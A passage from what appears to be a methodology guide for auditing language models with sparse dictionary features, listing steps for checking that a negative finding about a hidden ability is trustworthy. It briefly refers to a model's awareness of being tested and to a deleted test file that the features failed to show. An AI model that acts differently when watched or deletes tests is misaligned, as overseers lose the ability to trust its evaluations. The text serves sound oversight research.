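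3. Train probes for the ability on the original activation, the full reconstruction, the unexplained residual and the features that the auditor has managed to interpret. Test all four on kinds of prompts that didn't appear in training. A successful probe on the unexplained residual isn't a problem by itself, because the same information may also be in the features. But if the interpreted features do clearly worse than the original activation, they miss something relevant, and the auditor should stop. If the full reconstruction does well and the interpreted features don't, the information is probably in latents that nobody has understood yet.

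4. Train another dictionary on the unexplained residual, using text about the audited subject. If it contains relevant features that the general dictionary lacked, the earlier search was incomplete. The auditor should add the new features and repeat the previous steps. If each further dictionary keeps turning up more of them, there is no basis for saying that the search is finished.

5. Compare the features with methods that read the full activation, such as linear probes and activation verbalisers. These can be wrong too. In the tests of Anthropic on Mythos Preview, a probe for awareness of being tested was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. Still, if such a method repeatedly detects the concept where the features show nothing, as happened with the deleted test file, the auditor should not report that the concept is absent.

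6. Estimate coverage with planted cases, and report it next to every negative finding. If the audit finds 18 of 20 planted abilities, the estimate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. For an ability that had a 20% probability beforehand, a negative result then leaves about 2% at the central estimate and 7% at the lower end of the interval. The planted abilities should be about as rare and as hard to recognise as the one in question, or the estimate will be too high. Without such an estimate, the auditor can report only that the search found no feature, along with the layer, the size of the dictionary and the splice cost on the relevant text.
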